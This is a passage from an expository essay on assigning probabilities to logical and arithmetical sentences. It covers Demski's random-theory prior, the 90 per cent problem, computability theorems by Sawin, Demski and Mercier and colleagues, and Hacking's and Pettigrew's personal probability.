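the sum over all c of P(c) × log(P(c) / Q(c)).

This is 0 when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. For the whole language, one takes the limit over longer and longer lists of sentences. If the prior gives every consistent combination of the n sentences a positive probability, exactly one extension has the smallest relative entropy, and it has a simple form:

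P(φ) = the sum over all c of P(c) × Q(φ given c),

where c now ranges over the combinations of the n sentences. The reasoner changes the weights of the combinations to fit her opinions and leaves everything within each combination in its old proportions. To find the new weights, she multiplies each old one by a factor for every one of the n sentences that is true in that combination, and then by a common constant that makes the total 1. She chooses the factors so that all n probabilities come out right.

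For example, someone with the mixed raven prior might see the first raven poorly and assign probability 0.9 to "raven 1 is black". There are two combinations, black and not black. If the raven is black, the law has probability 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18; if not, it has probability 0. The law's new probability is therefore 0.9 × 0.18, about 0.16. The probability that the second raven is black becomes 0.9 × 0.59 + 0.1 × 0.5, about 0.58. When all the given opinions have probability 1, the method amounts to conditioning on them by Bayes' theorem, and all their logical consequences get probability 1 as well.

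The new assignment satisfies the Gaifman condition if the prior does. It is "least biased" only relative to that prior, because Hutter and colleagues say no absolute definition is possible. They illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host hides a prize behind one of three doors, lets the contestant choose a door, and then opens another that has nothing behind it. The standard answer is that the contestant should switch to the remaining door. To get this answer, Hutter and colleagues have to require a prior that treats the three doors alike, because their arbitrary list of models might not.

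### Existence without a procedure

None of this gives a way to calculate the prior. Drawing up the list requires knowing which sentences have a separating model, and no program can decide this for every sentence. The tree has the same defect, because it assigns probabilities to one sentence after another, and each step requires knowing which combinations are possible. Hutter and colleagues say that the tree "is not an algorithm".

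Hutter and colleagues suggest a way to approximate the prior. For a finite number of sentences and a fixed precision, finitely many trees are enough, each built to a finite depth. With weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the trees after the hundredth have a total weight of 1/101, so a hundred trees give every probability to within 0.01. If new sentences come up, the reasoner should extend her existing trees, because starting again with different choices each time could lead her to the wrong limit. The approximation requires a method for telling which combinations have separating models. Hutter and colleagues hope that even an incomplete or approximate method would be useful, but they do not supply one. Later theorems show that no program can produce guesses that converge to a prior of this kind.

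The paper also sketches an agent that records what it observes each second, notices that every raven so far has been black, and uses the probability that all ravens are black to decide what to do. Its designers call the agent "fictitious" because many of its steps are incomputable, and they leave approximating those steps as an open problem. In a later blog post, *Unifying Logic and Probability for Learning* (2015), one of them asks everyone who proposes a practical probabilistic logic to explain how it approximates Gaifman's theory.

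## Demski's random theories, 2012

A program can converge on a coherent, non-dogmatic prior if the prior doesn't have to satisfy the Gaifman condition. Abram Demski described such a prior in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). A process builds a theory at random, one sentence at a time, and the prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the theory ends up containing it.

### How the process works

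Demski's process draws each sentence from a random grammar, which picks each part of the sentence (a "not", an "and", a quantifier, a predicate) with a fixed probability. Predicates are numbered, and the grammar picks the number digit by digit, with a 1/11 chance for each of the ten digits and a 1/11 chance of stopping. It therefore picks number 7 with probability 1/121 and number 42 with probability 1/1331. Every sentence φ has a positive chance G(φ) of coming up in a given draw, which is usually much smaller for long sentences.

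The process then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty list, or with the axioms of a theory such as PA.
2. Draw a sentence.
3. If it contradicts the sentences already on the list, discard it. Otherwise add it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

Solomonoff's prior also favours simplicity, but it draws programs. It feeds random bits to a universal computer, and the probability of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with it. Demski considered applying this prior to logic by numbering the sentences and letting the nth bit record whether sentence n is true. But the prior doesn't take into account what the bits mean, so even after conditioning on A, it would still give some probability to "not A". Its programs also print their bits in order, while a search through proofs may settle sentence 1,000 long before sentence 3.

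Random theories can also predict sequences, because a sentence can state how a sequence begins. Demski conjectured, but did not prove, that they predict about as well as a variant of Solomonoff's prior, in that neither requires more than a constant multiple of the evidence the other requires. In this variant, programs may fill in the bits in any order and are discarded if they contradict themselves. A later version of Demski's process draws programs that print lists of sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument, with an admitted gap, that this version lacks the predictive strengths of Solomonoff's prior. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes another descendant, the Eisenstat prior, in which the order of proofs cannot skew the probabilities.

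### An example with four sentences

Suppose the process can draw only four sentences: a with probability 0.4, "not a" with 0.3, "a and b" with 0.2, and "not b" with 0.1. It keeps whatever it draws first. The table shows what can happen next.

| First draw | Chance | What can still change the theory | Final theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | "a and b" or "not b", at odds of 2 to 1 | both true: 0.267; only a true: 0.133 |
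| not a | 0.3 | "not b" | neither true: 0.3 |
| a and b | 0.2 | nothing | both true: 0.2 |
| not b | 0.1 | a or "not a", at odds of 4 to 3 | only a true: 0.057; neither true: 0.043 |

In the first row, for example, the process discards "not a" whenever it comes up, and drawing "a" again changes nothing, so the process continues until it draws "a and b" or "not b". The sentence "a and b" is twice as likely as "not b" to come up first, so it gets two thirds of the 0.4.

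The last column adds up to 0.467 for "both true", 0.190 for "only a true", 0 for "only b true" and 0.343 for "neither true". These are nonnegative weights on the rows of a truth table and they add up to 1, so the probabilities are coherent. P(a) is 0.467 + 0.190 = 0.657, and P(b) is 0.467. P(a) is higher than the 4/7 (0.571) that the draws of a and "not a" alone would give, because "a and b" also implies a.

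The combination "b and not a" is consistent but has probability 0, because the only one of the four sentences that implies b also implies a. Demski's full process avoids this because it can draw any sentence, including "b and not a".

### Coherence and an open mind

To prove that the prior is coherent, Demski shows that random theories contain their own logical consequences. The argument is easiest to follow in terms of completions. For any sentence φ, the list can never contradict both φ and "not φ", because it would then contradict itself. So while neither is on the list, each draw has at least probability g of adding one of them, where g is the smaller of G(φ) and G(not φ). The probability that neither has been added after k draws is at most (1 − g)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows. The process therefore eventually adds every sentence or its negation with probability 1.

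The finished list is also consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences, and the process would have discarded the last of these. The list is therefore a completion, so the process defines a measure on completions. By Gaifman's result, any such measure gives coherent probabilities.

The prior is non-dogmatic because the process keeps any sentence φ consistent with the axioms if it draws φ first. It draws φ first with probability G(φ), which is above 0, so P(φ) is at least G(φ). For example, if G gives a sentence of n symbols a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, a consistent sentence of 20 symbols has a prior probability of at least about one in a million.

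This open-mindedness rules out the Gaifman condition, since a prior that starts from PA's axioms gives the sentence "PA is inconsistent" a positive probability.

The condition also fails for empirical laws. Suppose the ravens are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and consider this sentence: "Raven 0 is wild, the raven after a wild one is always wild, all wild ravens are black, and some raven is not black." It implies that every numbered raven is black but some raven without a number is not, so the law "all ravens are black" is false. The sentence is consistent, so it has a positive probability, and observing numbered ravens that are black can never lower that probability. If the law starts at 0.1 and this sentence at 0.01, such observations can never raise the law's probability above 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91.

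Demski acknowledges that the probability of a law need not approach 1 as more of its instances are confirmed. He says this fits first-order logic (the kind PA uses, with variables for objects only) but seems undesirable in other cases. First-order logic cannot state that 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only numbers, so it cannot rule out an exception that is none of these.

Demski's prior can be uncertain about arithmetic. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but independent of PA. Once the reasoner has accepted PA's axioms, Hutter and colleagues' prior gives the conjecture probability 1, while Demski's gives it a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Checking more even numbers won't change Demski's probability, because each instance is a theorem of PA and already has probability 1.

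### Late contradictions

No program can carry out the process exactly, because step 3 requires knowing whether a sentence contradicts the list, and a search for contradictions may take arbitrarily long to find one.

No other method can compute the prior either. Suppose a program could calculate P(φ) to any precision. If φ is a theorem, P(φ) is 1. If φ is not a theorem, "not φ" is consistent and has a probability of at least G(not φ), so P(φ) is at most 1 − G(not φ). The program could calculate G(not φ) from the grammar, then calculate P(φ) precisely enough to tell the two cases apart. It could therefore decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem, which no program can do.

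Demski's program for approximating the prior estimates the probability of a sentence A by building many random theories and counting how many contain A. In round t it starts a new list and adds random sentences one at a time. After each addition, it spends time t looking for a contradiction, and if it finds one, it removes the latest sentence. The round ends when the list contains A or "not A", and the program adds one to its count of yeses or noes. Both counts start at 1, so the estimate, which is the fraction of yeses, starts at 1/2.

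In the example with four sentences, suppose that the search at first has time to find only the contradiction between a and "not a". Each round then keeps whichever of the two comes up first, which is a with probability 0.571. Once the search also has time to find the contradictions that involve "a and b", the probability that a round keeps a rises to 0.657. The early rounds stay in the count, but their share of it shrinks towards zero.

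However long the program searches, it misses some contradictions in the full language. But for any finite collection of possible lists, a long enough search finds every contradiction among them, and the lists outside a large enough collection have a tiny total probability. The estimates therefore converge to P(A). A program can also compute the estimates without random numbers by adding up the probabilities of the possible runs, so the prior is limit-computable.

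Demski (2009), in *prior over assertions*, an early sketch of the idea, compared approximating this prior with approximating Solomonoff's. The estimate of Solomonoff's prior for a sequence only rises, as more programs are found to print that sequence. With theories, the approximating program must sometimes take probability away when a theory that has made predictions turns out to be inconsistent. Demski likened such a theory to a computer with a "self-destruct" command that withdraws all its output. The estimates still converge because each theory can self-destruct only once. A comment under *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction* adds that the remaining error has a bound, but not a computable one. If a program could calculate bounds that shrink to zero, it could compute the prior.

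### Estimates before the proof

The estimates are also interesting before they converge, since a reasoner with limited time has only these early estimates. Demski quotes Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who falsely believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this implied that 0 = 1. A coherent prior cannot represent Mersenne's state of mind, but the program can, because in an early round it may keep the sentence "2^67 − 1 is prime" if it has not had time to find the factors.

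Until the program has time to prove a theorem, it treats the theorem like any unprovable sentence. Its estimate for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" depends on what it tends to draw first. If it is equally likely to draw the sentence and its negation, the estimate is about 1/2. If it also has time to find that exactly one of the ten possible digits must be right, and the grammar treats the ten alike, the estimate is about 1/10.

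Demski also expects that if a law has a proof too long to find, its estimated probability will tend to rise as the program finds that more of the law's instances are true. He could not make this precise without further assumptions about the program, and he did not claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a method like his guarantees certainty only about theorems with short proofs and does not constrain its estimates for any other theorems.

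### The 90 per cent problem

Paul Christiano found a different fault, which affects the prior itself and not only its approximations. Jeremy Hahn wrote it up in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. If a reasoner learns that exactly 90 per cent of a long list of similar sentences are true, and knows nothing else about them, she should give each a probability of about 0.9. Demski's prior gives some of them about 0.5.

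An example with ten sentences, exactly nine of them true, shows why. Suppose the process already has this fact on its list and is equally likely to draw each sentence and its negation. It settles the first sentence by a fair coin toss, so that sentence is true with probability 1/2. If it is false, the other nine must be true. If it is true, the process tosses a coin for the second sentence, which is therefore true with probability 3/4. The third is true with probability 7/8, and each of the last two with probability 511/512. The ten probabilities average 0.9, but the sentences that the process settles early get much less than that.

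Hahn's list has 10^100 sentences, φ(1), φ(2) and so on, with no logical connections among them. Ten per cent of them, or 10^99, are false. The process makes each of about the first 2 × 10^99 sentences it reaches true or false with equal probability. By then about 10^99 have come out false, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 must all be true. If the process took the sentences in a random order, each would be equally likely to come early or late and would have probability 0.9, but the process tends to draw short sentences first.

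A sentence such as φ(1) is short and comes early, so its probability is about 0.5. The same is true of φ(c), where c is the number formed by the last hundred digits of the whole-number part of π × 7^(7^(7^7)), because c has a short formula despite being huge and looking random. Under this prior, sentences about numbers with short names are five times as likely to be exceptions as they should be, even though a number's name has nothing to do with whether φ is true of it.

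Fallenstein (2013) presented the problem online in *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, and a commenter disputed the calculation. Suppose we know that exactly one of three sentences, a, b and c, is true. If the process first settles all three by coin tosses, the eight combinations are equally likely. Conditioning on the information leaves three combinations, and sentence a is true in one of them, so its probability is 1/3. Hahn's method puts the information on the list before any coin is tossed and gives sentence a probability 1/2. The commenter argued that this is not the same as conditioning.

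Hahn replied that the process can also draw the statistical statement itself. Suppose it settles a first, then the statement "exactly one of a, b and c is true", and then b and c. The coin toss makes the statement true half the time whether or not a is true, so ordinary conditioning on the statement leaves a at 1/2 and gives b and c 1/4 each, which still favours a.

The reply is right for Hahn's long list. The chance that exactly 90 per cent of 10^100 fair coins come up heads is roughly 1 in 2^(5 × 10^99). The statistical statement can be written in perhaps a few hundred symbols, so the process is far more likely to draw it directly than to make it true by accident. Therefore, in almost all the random theories that contain the statement, the process drew it, or something that implies it, before settling more than a tiny part of the list.

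Demski was not convinced that the problem was serious. Hahn's calculation leaves out that the reasoner's information also favours theories with a simple pattern, such as "φ(n) is true unless n is divisible by 10". A further reply defending the prior described how it could learn a frequency from observations. For example, if φ(n) holds whenever either of two unrelated properties holds, and each property behaves like a fair coin toss, then φ(n) is true three quarters of the time. More complicated combinations come closer to 90 per cent. According to the same reply, however, the shorter sentences might still end up closer to 50 per cent. A sentence like φ(1) is shorter than any such pattern, so the process will often settle it first.

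Another commenter suggested drawing sentences from a finite set with equal probability, which would remove the advantage of short names. It would also remove the preference for simple theories, which one reply called the point of the prior. Hahn thought it more promising to change what the reasoner learns. The reasoner would learn that a sentence drawn from the list with the process's own weights is true with probability 0.9, rather than that 90 per cent of the sentences are true. Short sentences would then count for more in the statistic as well. The language has no way to refer to those weights, so this would require new symbols and an extended definition of coherence.

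## What computability rules out: theorems of 2013 and 2026

Under Hutter and colleagues' prior, the probability of a universal law can approach 1 as its instances are checked, but no known program approximates this prior. A known program does approximate Demski's prior, but some true laws never get a probability near 1 under it, however many instances are checked. No prior can have both advantages. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved part of this in 2013, and Mercier and colleagues proved more in 2026.

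Mercier and colleagues start from two conditions that Putnam placed on inductive logic, the project of measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible to a reasoner. Putnam's eventual goal was a language that could formalize all of empirical science. Mercier and colleagues require only that it include arithmetic, although they expect physics and statistics to need much more. They consider probabilities most accessible when they are computable. They rank noncomputable assignments by the complexity of the arithmetical formulas that define them, and count an assignment as inaccessible if no such formula defines it.

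### Certainty about every truth of arithmetic

Any assignment that is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the ordinary natural numbers and 0 to every false one. Gaifman and Snir guaranteed this by admitting only models with the ordinary numbers. Mercier and colleagues admit every model of PA, but coherence and the Gaifman condition together still force the same probabilities.

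The proof adds one quantifier at a time. PA proves every true sentence that a finite computation can check, such as "17 is prime", and refutes every false one, so coherence alone gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones probability 0. The next step concerns a sentence "there is an x such that F(x)" whose instances F(0), F(1) and so on already have the right probabilities.

- If some instance F(k) is true, it has probability 1. The whole sentence follows from it and so has probability 1 too.
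- If every instance is false, "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)" has probability 0 for each n, because its probability is at most a sum of n + 1 zeros. By the Gaifman condition, the probability of the whole sentence is the limit of these zeros, which is 0.

A sentence "for all x, F(x)" is equivalent to the negation of "there is an x such that not F(x)", so it also gets the right value. Repeating the step covers sentences with any number of quantifiers. The twin prime conjecture requires the step twice, first for "there is a pair of twin primes larger than n" at each number n, and then for the conjecture itself.

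The argument uses the Gaifman condition only in the case where every instance is false. Without the condition, "PA is inconsistent" could have any probability, although PA refutes each of its instances. Mercier and colleagues overlook this in their own proof, because they start with sentences of the form "there is an x such that F(x)" and rely on PA to settle them. Starting one step earlier repairs the proof. In their statement of the theorem, the rule for mutually exclusive sentences also has a misprint, a product in place of a sum. The probabilities of φ and "not φ" would then have to multiply to 1, so every sentence would have probability 1.

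Tarski's theorem now applies. Gödel showed how to construct, for any property that arithmetic can define, a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that property. If arithmetic could define the property of being the code of a true sentence, it could also define the negation of that property, and Gödel's method would produce a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". That sentence would be true exactly if it were not true, so arithmetic cannot define truth.

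If an arithmetical formula defined an assignment of the kind in the theorem, it would give, for each sentence φ and each n, a fraction within 2^(−n) of P(φ). The true sentences would then be exactly those whose nth fraction is within 2^(−n) of 1 for every n. That would define truth in arithmetic, which no arithmetical formula can do. The assignment is therefore not computable, nor can it be obtained from a computable function by taking any finite number of nested limits.

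This settles the question that Hutter and colleagues left open about approximating their prior. Once a reasoner conditions on the axioms of arithmetic, the prior gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. Each conditional probability is the ratio of two of the prior's values, so if a program's guesses converged to the prior, their ratios would converge to these conditional probabilities, which is impossible. An incomplete test for separating models might still give useful estimates for some sentences, but no choice of models or trees can make the estimates converge to the right value for every sentence.

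Gaifman and Snir asked for definable values only on elementary sentences. Mercier and colleagues consider a less severe restriction. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences with at most a fixed number of changes between "for all" and "there is", so a prior could be definable over each such class. But a computable prior would then cover only arithmetical sentences in which every quantifier has an upper bound, as in "for all x below 1,000", and Mercier and colleagues reject this restriction as "draconian".

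They give up the Gaifman condition instead, though they grant there are good reasons for it. An empiricist may hold that nothing should remain uncertain after every observation in an infinite sequence has been made. Someone with more practical aims may want inductive logic only for the things people will actually come across, which can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Statisticians define the long-run behaviour of their methods in terms of infinite sequences of observations.

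### No computable assignment is coherent

Without the Gaifman condition, the only remaining requirement is coherence over PA. Demski's prior is coherent, but no program can compute it. It gives probability 1 only to theorems, so a program that computed it could tell theorems from other sentences. Mercier and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that the same reasoning covers any assignment that gives every theorem probability 1, but such an assignment can also give probability 1 to sentences that PA does not prove. A probability of 1 then does not show that a sentence is a theorem. Their actual proof uses a different argument.

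Suppose a program could compute a coherent assignment P. A second program could then go through all sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation. Let A be the conjunction of everything it has accepted so far, and suppose that P(A) is above 0. For the next sentence φ, coherence requires

P(A and φ) + P(A and not φ) = P(A),

so at least one of the two probabilities on the left is above 0. The program computes both more and more precisely until one of them is certain to be positive, for instance when an estimate is 0.004 and the error is at most 0.001. It then accepts φ or "not φ" accordingly and moves on. It cannot get stuck, even if one of the two probabilities is exactly 0, because the other one will eventually show itself to be positive.

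The sentences accepted up to any point have positive joint probability, so PA does not refute them. As with Demski's random theories, the infinite collection is then consistent too, and it contains each sentence or its negation. The program therefore computes a completion of PA.

No program can compute a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic (PA). If one could, someone could write a program D that checks whether the completion contains the sentence "D outputs 0", then outputs 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. (D can refer to its own text by a method much like Gödel's.) In both cases D halts, and PA proves what it outputs. If the completion contains "D outputs 0", D outputs 1, so the completion contains a sentence that PA refutes. If the completion doesn't contain it, D outputs 0, so the completion lacks a theorem of PA.

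Mercier and colleagues also consider programs whose guesses only ever rise towards the right value, so that each guess is a lower bound on the probability. For a coherent assignment, this would be no weaker a requirement than computability. If the lower bounds so far are 0.3 for P(φ) and 0.6 for P(not φ), then P(φ) lies between 0.3 and 0.4, since the two probabilities add up to 1. This interval shrinks towards zero width as both bounds rise, so a program can compute P(φ) to any required precision by waiting until the interval is narrow enough. The same holds for guesses that only fall.

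This argument does not apply to Solomonoff's prior. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of a sequence's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the sequence. A lower bound on the probability of one continuation therefore gives no upper bound on the other.

### Assignments that a program can approach

Guesses that move both up and down can converge to a coherent assignment. Demski's prior is one example. A simpler one uses the completion named after the logician Adolf Lindenbaum, which is built by adding each sentence in turn, or its negation where consistency requires it. Sentences in the completion get probability 1 and all others get 0. This assignment is coherent because the completion contains every theorem, no contradictions, and at most one of any two mutually exclusive sentences.

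A program can approach this completion by repeating the construction with more and more time to search for refutations. It starts by guessing that the first sentence is in the completion, and reverses this guess at most once, if it finds a refutation. The guess about the second sentence can change once before that reversal, once at the same time, and once after it, so at most three times. In general, the guess about the nth sentence can change at most 2^n − 1 times, so every guess eventually stops changing. But for the hundredth sentence this limit is about 10^30, and nothing indicates how long the program will search before the last change.

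Mercier and colleagues take the idea from the logician Solomon Feferman, who observed in 1960 that PA can define completions of itself, although it cannot prove that they are completions. They point out that the resulting prior is of little use for learning. It gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, and conditioning cannot change those probabilities.

Their remedy is to build several completions from different starting points and mix them. For example, one could start from PA together with each of three possible records of two coin tosses:

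| Record at the start | Weight | Weight after the first toss lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| heads, tails | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| tails, tails | 0.2 | 0 |

At first, heads on the second toss has probability 0.5. After the first toss lands heads, it has probability 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A program can approach each of the three completions, so it can also approach the mixture and the conditional probabilities.

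A mixture of three completions is still very dogmatic, because any sentence false in all three has probability 0. Mixing infinitely many completions solves this. The ith completion starts with the ith sentence, if that sentence is consistent with PA, and has weight 1/(i(i + 1)), as in Hutter and colleagues' construction. Every sentence consistent with PA then has positive probability. As with Hutter and colleagues' trees, finitely many completions are enough for any fixed precision, so a program can approach this mixture too. The mixture is coherent, non-dogmatic and limit-computable, like Demski's prior, but it depends on the arbitrary order in which the sentences are listed and gives no particular extra weight to simple theories.

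### Believing every true Π1 sentence

One could try to keep the Gaifman condition for only the simplest laws, the Π1 sentences, since the first theorem may not require dropping it altogether. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so a coherent assignment already gives it probability 0. The restricted condition adds only that every true Π1 sentence have probability 1. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, a program's guesses for its probability should approach 1, whether or not it has a proof.

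Sawin and Demski found a drawback to this at a MIRI workshop in July 2013. According to MIRI's *New report*, which announced their write-up in 2014, a reasoner who comes to believe true Π1 sentences in this way and satisfies some plausible coherence properties must give "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short true Π2 sentences.

A self-referring sentence shows how this can happen. Write P_n(φ) for the program's nth guess at the probability of φ, and choose a small number ε, such as 0.01. Gödel's method supplies a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to:

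for every m there is an n greater than m such that P_n(ψ) < ε.

This sentence is true exactly if the guesses for ψ fall below ε infinitely often. It is Π2 because a finite computation can check whether any particular guess is below ε.

Suppose ψ is false. Then, after some number m, every guess for ψ is at least ε. The sentence "P_n(ψ) is at least ε for every n greater than m" is therefore a true Π1 sentence, so the program's guesses for it approach 1. But PA proves that this sentence and ψ cannot both be true, so the guesses for ψ must approach 0. They eventually fall below ε, which contradicts the supposition.

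So ψ is true, and the guesses for it fall below ε infinitely often. If they converge, their limit is at most ε. ψ need not be long, since it contains little more than the program's text and the number ε. Replacing ε in the sentence by 1/m, with m starting at 1, lowers this bound on the limit to 0, since the guesses then have to fall below 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

This argument uses coherence only to conclude that if the guesses for one sentence approach 1, the guesses for any sentence that PA proves incompatible with it approach 0. A crude program can satisfy that condition and still have its guesses approach 1 for every true Π1 sentence. It guesses 1 for each Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample, and 0 for everything else. It does as badly on Π2 sentences as the theorem implies.

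If the guesses converge for every sentence and the limit is fully coherent, they cannot meet the demand about Π1 sentences at all. The proof has the program add a verdict to its guesses for each sentence. The verdict starts as "no", changes to "yes" when the guess reaches 2/3, and changes back to "no" when the guess falls to 1/3. Since the guesses converge, each verdict eventually stops changing. Let λ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "from some point on, the verdict on λ is always no".

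- If the verdict settles on "no" after step m, then "the verdict on λ is no at every step after m" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. It implies λ, so λ has probability 1 as well. The guesses for λ then rise past 2/3 and the verdict changes to "yes".
- If it settles on "yes" after step m, then "the verdict on λ is yes at every step after m" has probability 1. It excludes λ, so λ has probability 0. The guesses for λ then fall past 1/3 and the verdict changes to "no".

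Both cases lead to a contradiction, so a coherent, limit-computable assignment must give some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1. Sawin and Demski's theorem therefore matters for programs that satisfy only some of the coherence conditions, or whose guesses for some sentences never converge.

Demski's prior falls short in this way because it gives the consistency of PA a probability below 1. The argument about verdicts applies equally to the most dogmatic assignments, such as a single Lindenbaum completion, so the prior's open-mindedness is not the cause. If we add the consistency of PA as an axiom, that sentence becomes certain, but some other true Π1 sentence then has a probability below 1.

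Gaifman and Snir also proved that some priors give probability 0 to a Π2 sentence, but those priors assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, which no program's guesses can match. Their sentence is also about an empirical predicate, whereas Sawin and Demski's is a sentence of pure arithmetic about the behaviour of a program.

### Whether a limit is enough

Limit-computability is therefore the best that a coherent assignment over PA can offer, and Mercier and colleagues find it "wholly unsatisfying" because it comes without an error bound. "For finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile," they write, and they consider such an assignment as useless in practice as one that arithmetic cannot define. They do not object to long-run guarantees as such, and think that Keynes's quip that in the long run we are all dead dismisses them too quickly. Conditioning on evidence does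 not help, because a program can only approach the conditional probabilities in the limit too.

Mercier and colleagues are right that nobody can use the limit directly. But they go too far in comparing it with an undefinable assignment, because a limit-computable assignment comes with a program whose guesses may be good long before they converge. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore treat coherence as a condition on the limit and look for further conditions on the guesses. Some guesses also have a known error. When a program finds a proof of a sentence, it can set that sentence's probability to 1 and leave it there, so the error is zero. Logical inductors, whose prices converge to a limit-computable assignment, belong to this line of work, which Mercier and colleagues do not cite.

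No coherent assignment can have the general error bound they find missing, because a program could use that bound to compute the assignment, which the second theorem rules out. Statistics also has less of an advantage than their comparison suggests. Statisticians know how fast an estimate approaches the truth because they assume something about the source of the data, such as that the observations are independent. Gaifman and Snir's convergence theorem assumes less and gives no rate either.

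If no program can achieve coherence, it is debatable whether rationality still requires it. The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideal standards that no real thinker can satisfy, partly because standards tailored to particular limitations vary with the thinker and the situation. David Thorstad replies that what is rational for someone does depend on her abilities, and that fixed features of her mind, such as the size of her working memory, show which limitations should count. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* takes a position between them. It considers only one limitation, which holds for everyone, that a reasoner can do no more than a computer program with unlimited time and memory. On this view, if even such a reasoner cannot satisfy a norm, real people are not obliged to satisfy it, though they are not obliged to violate it either.

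By that standard, nobody is obliged to be coherent over PA. The problem comes from requiring certainty about every theorem rather than from the rules of probability themselves. Lopez-Wild notes that most of the probability measures statisticians use are computable. Carr's defence of ideals still allows coherence to describe perfect knowledge, but Lopez-Wild objects that a purely ideal standard gives us no way to distinguish a careful planner from someone who consults horoscopes, since both fall short of it.

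Mercier and colleagues also propose weakening the demand for certainty about theorems. They suggest spreading probability over "impossible worlds", which may contain contradictions that the reasoner has not noticed. Instead of having to know every theorem of PA, she would only have to give B probability 1 once she has learned both A and "if A then B". They leave open whether a computable assignment of this kind could learn logic in any interesting sense.

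## Relaxing the rules for limited reasoners: Hacking to Christiano, 1967 to 2014

The idea that a reasoner should be held responsible only for the logic she has learned is much older than Mercier and colleagues' paper. I. J. Good, who raised the problem of logical omniscience in 1950, held that thinking can change a probability without any new observation. He later called such probabilities "dynamic" and illustrated them with chess. The rules and the position on the board determine whether White can force a win, but a player's probability that White can do so reasonably changes as she works through more lines of play.

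The statistician Leonard Savage, who had set out the best-known axioms for personal probability, discussed the cost of computation in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can satisfy the axioms only by computing the digit, which is a waste if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for this cost. He suspected that any attempt would lead to a paradox, but he could not prove it.

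### Worlds a person has not ruled out

In the same year Ian Hacking proposed a weaker theory in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. A person may know A, know "if A then B", and still not believe B because she has not put the two together. Hacking therefore applied the rules of probability only to logical relations the person knows. Once she knows that A implies B, P(A) must not exceed P(B). Until then she may give the two probabilities any values.

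The Dutch book argument can support this theory as well as the usual one. A Dutch book is a set of bets on which the bettor loses money in every possible world, so the argument depends on which worlds count as possible. The usual version counts the logically consistent worlds, while Hacking counted those that are possible as far as the bettor can tell, which he called personally possible.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, defends this choice by asking which set of worlds makes it irrational to pick an option when another does better in every world in the set. If the set held only the actual world, everyone who lost a bet would have been irrational. Including every metaphysically possible world still makes the test too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture are the same man in all of those worlds, but someone who never learned that he changed his name may reasonably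 bet on one and against the other. Pettigrew thinks the same is true of logic, because a person may not have reasoned long enough to rule out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes.

His rule, Personal Probabilism, requires a person's probabilities to be a weighted average of the truth values that her sentences have in her personally possible worlds. A theorem of de Finetti's shows that she is immune to Dutch books over those worlds if and only if she follows the rule. If she has ruled out all the inconsistent worlds and no others, the rule amounts to ordinary coherence.

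### Three sentences and an unnoticed link

Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B" but the reasoner has not noticed. For her there are eight possible worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and every choice of three probabilities is a mixture of the eight. She may, for instance, give A probability 0.5, B 0.4 and C 0.3.

A bookmaker who has noticed the link can sell her a ticket on A for 50 cents and buy a ticket on C from her for 30 cents. Each ticket pays a dollar if its sentence is true. She starts 20 cents down. If A is true, so is C, and the two payments cancel. If only B is true, she owes a dollar on C. So she loses at least 20 cents whatever happens. But as far as she can tell, A might be true and C false, in which case she would gain 80 cents.

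When she notices that C is "A or B", she rules out the four worlds in which C has the wrong truth value. With only the remaining worlds, P(C) must be at least as high as both P(A) and P(B), and no higher than their sum. If she keeps P(A) at 0.5 and P(B) at 0.4, P(C) must be between 0.5 and 0.9. If she later learns that A and B cannot both be true, P(C) must be exactly 0.9.

An argument from accuracy, which James Joyce introduced in 1998, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the error of a probability is its squared distance from 1 if the sentence is true and from 0 if it is false. We can then compare her values, 0.5 for A and 0.3 for C, with 0.4 for both.

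| A | C | Error of 0.5 and 0.3 | Error of 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| false | true | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| false | false | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| true | false | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The alternative is more accurate than her own values in the first three rows. Her values are more accurate in the last row, which she can't rule out until she notices the link. After that, the alternative is more accurate in every remaining row.

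These arguments restrict her new probabilities but don't determine them. Suppose Ruth and Tom both start with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 but would distribute probability differently over the eight worlds.

| A | B | C | Ruth | Tom | Once they notice that C is "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.30 | 0.06 | possible |
| true | true | false | 0.10 | 0.14 | ruled out |
| true | false | true | 0 | 0.09 | possible |
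| true | false | false | 0.10 | 0.21 | ruled out |
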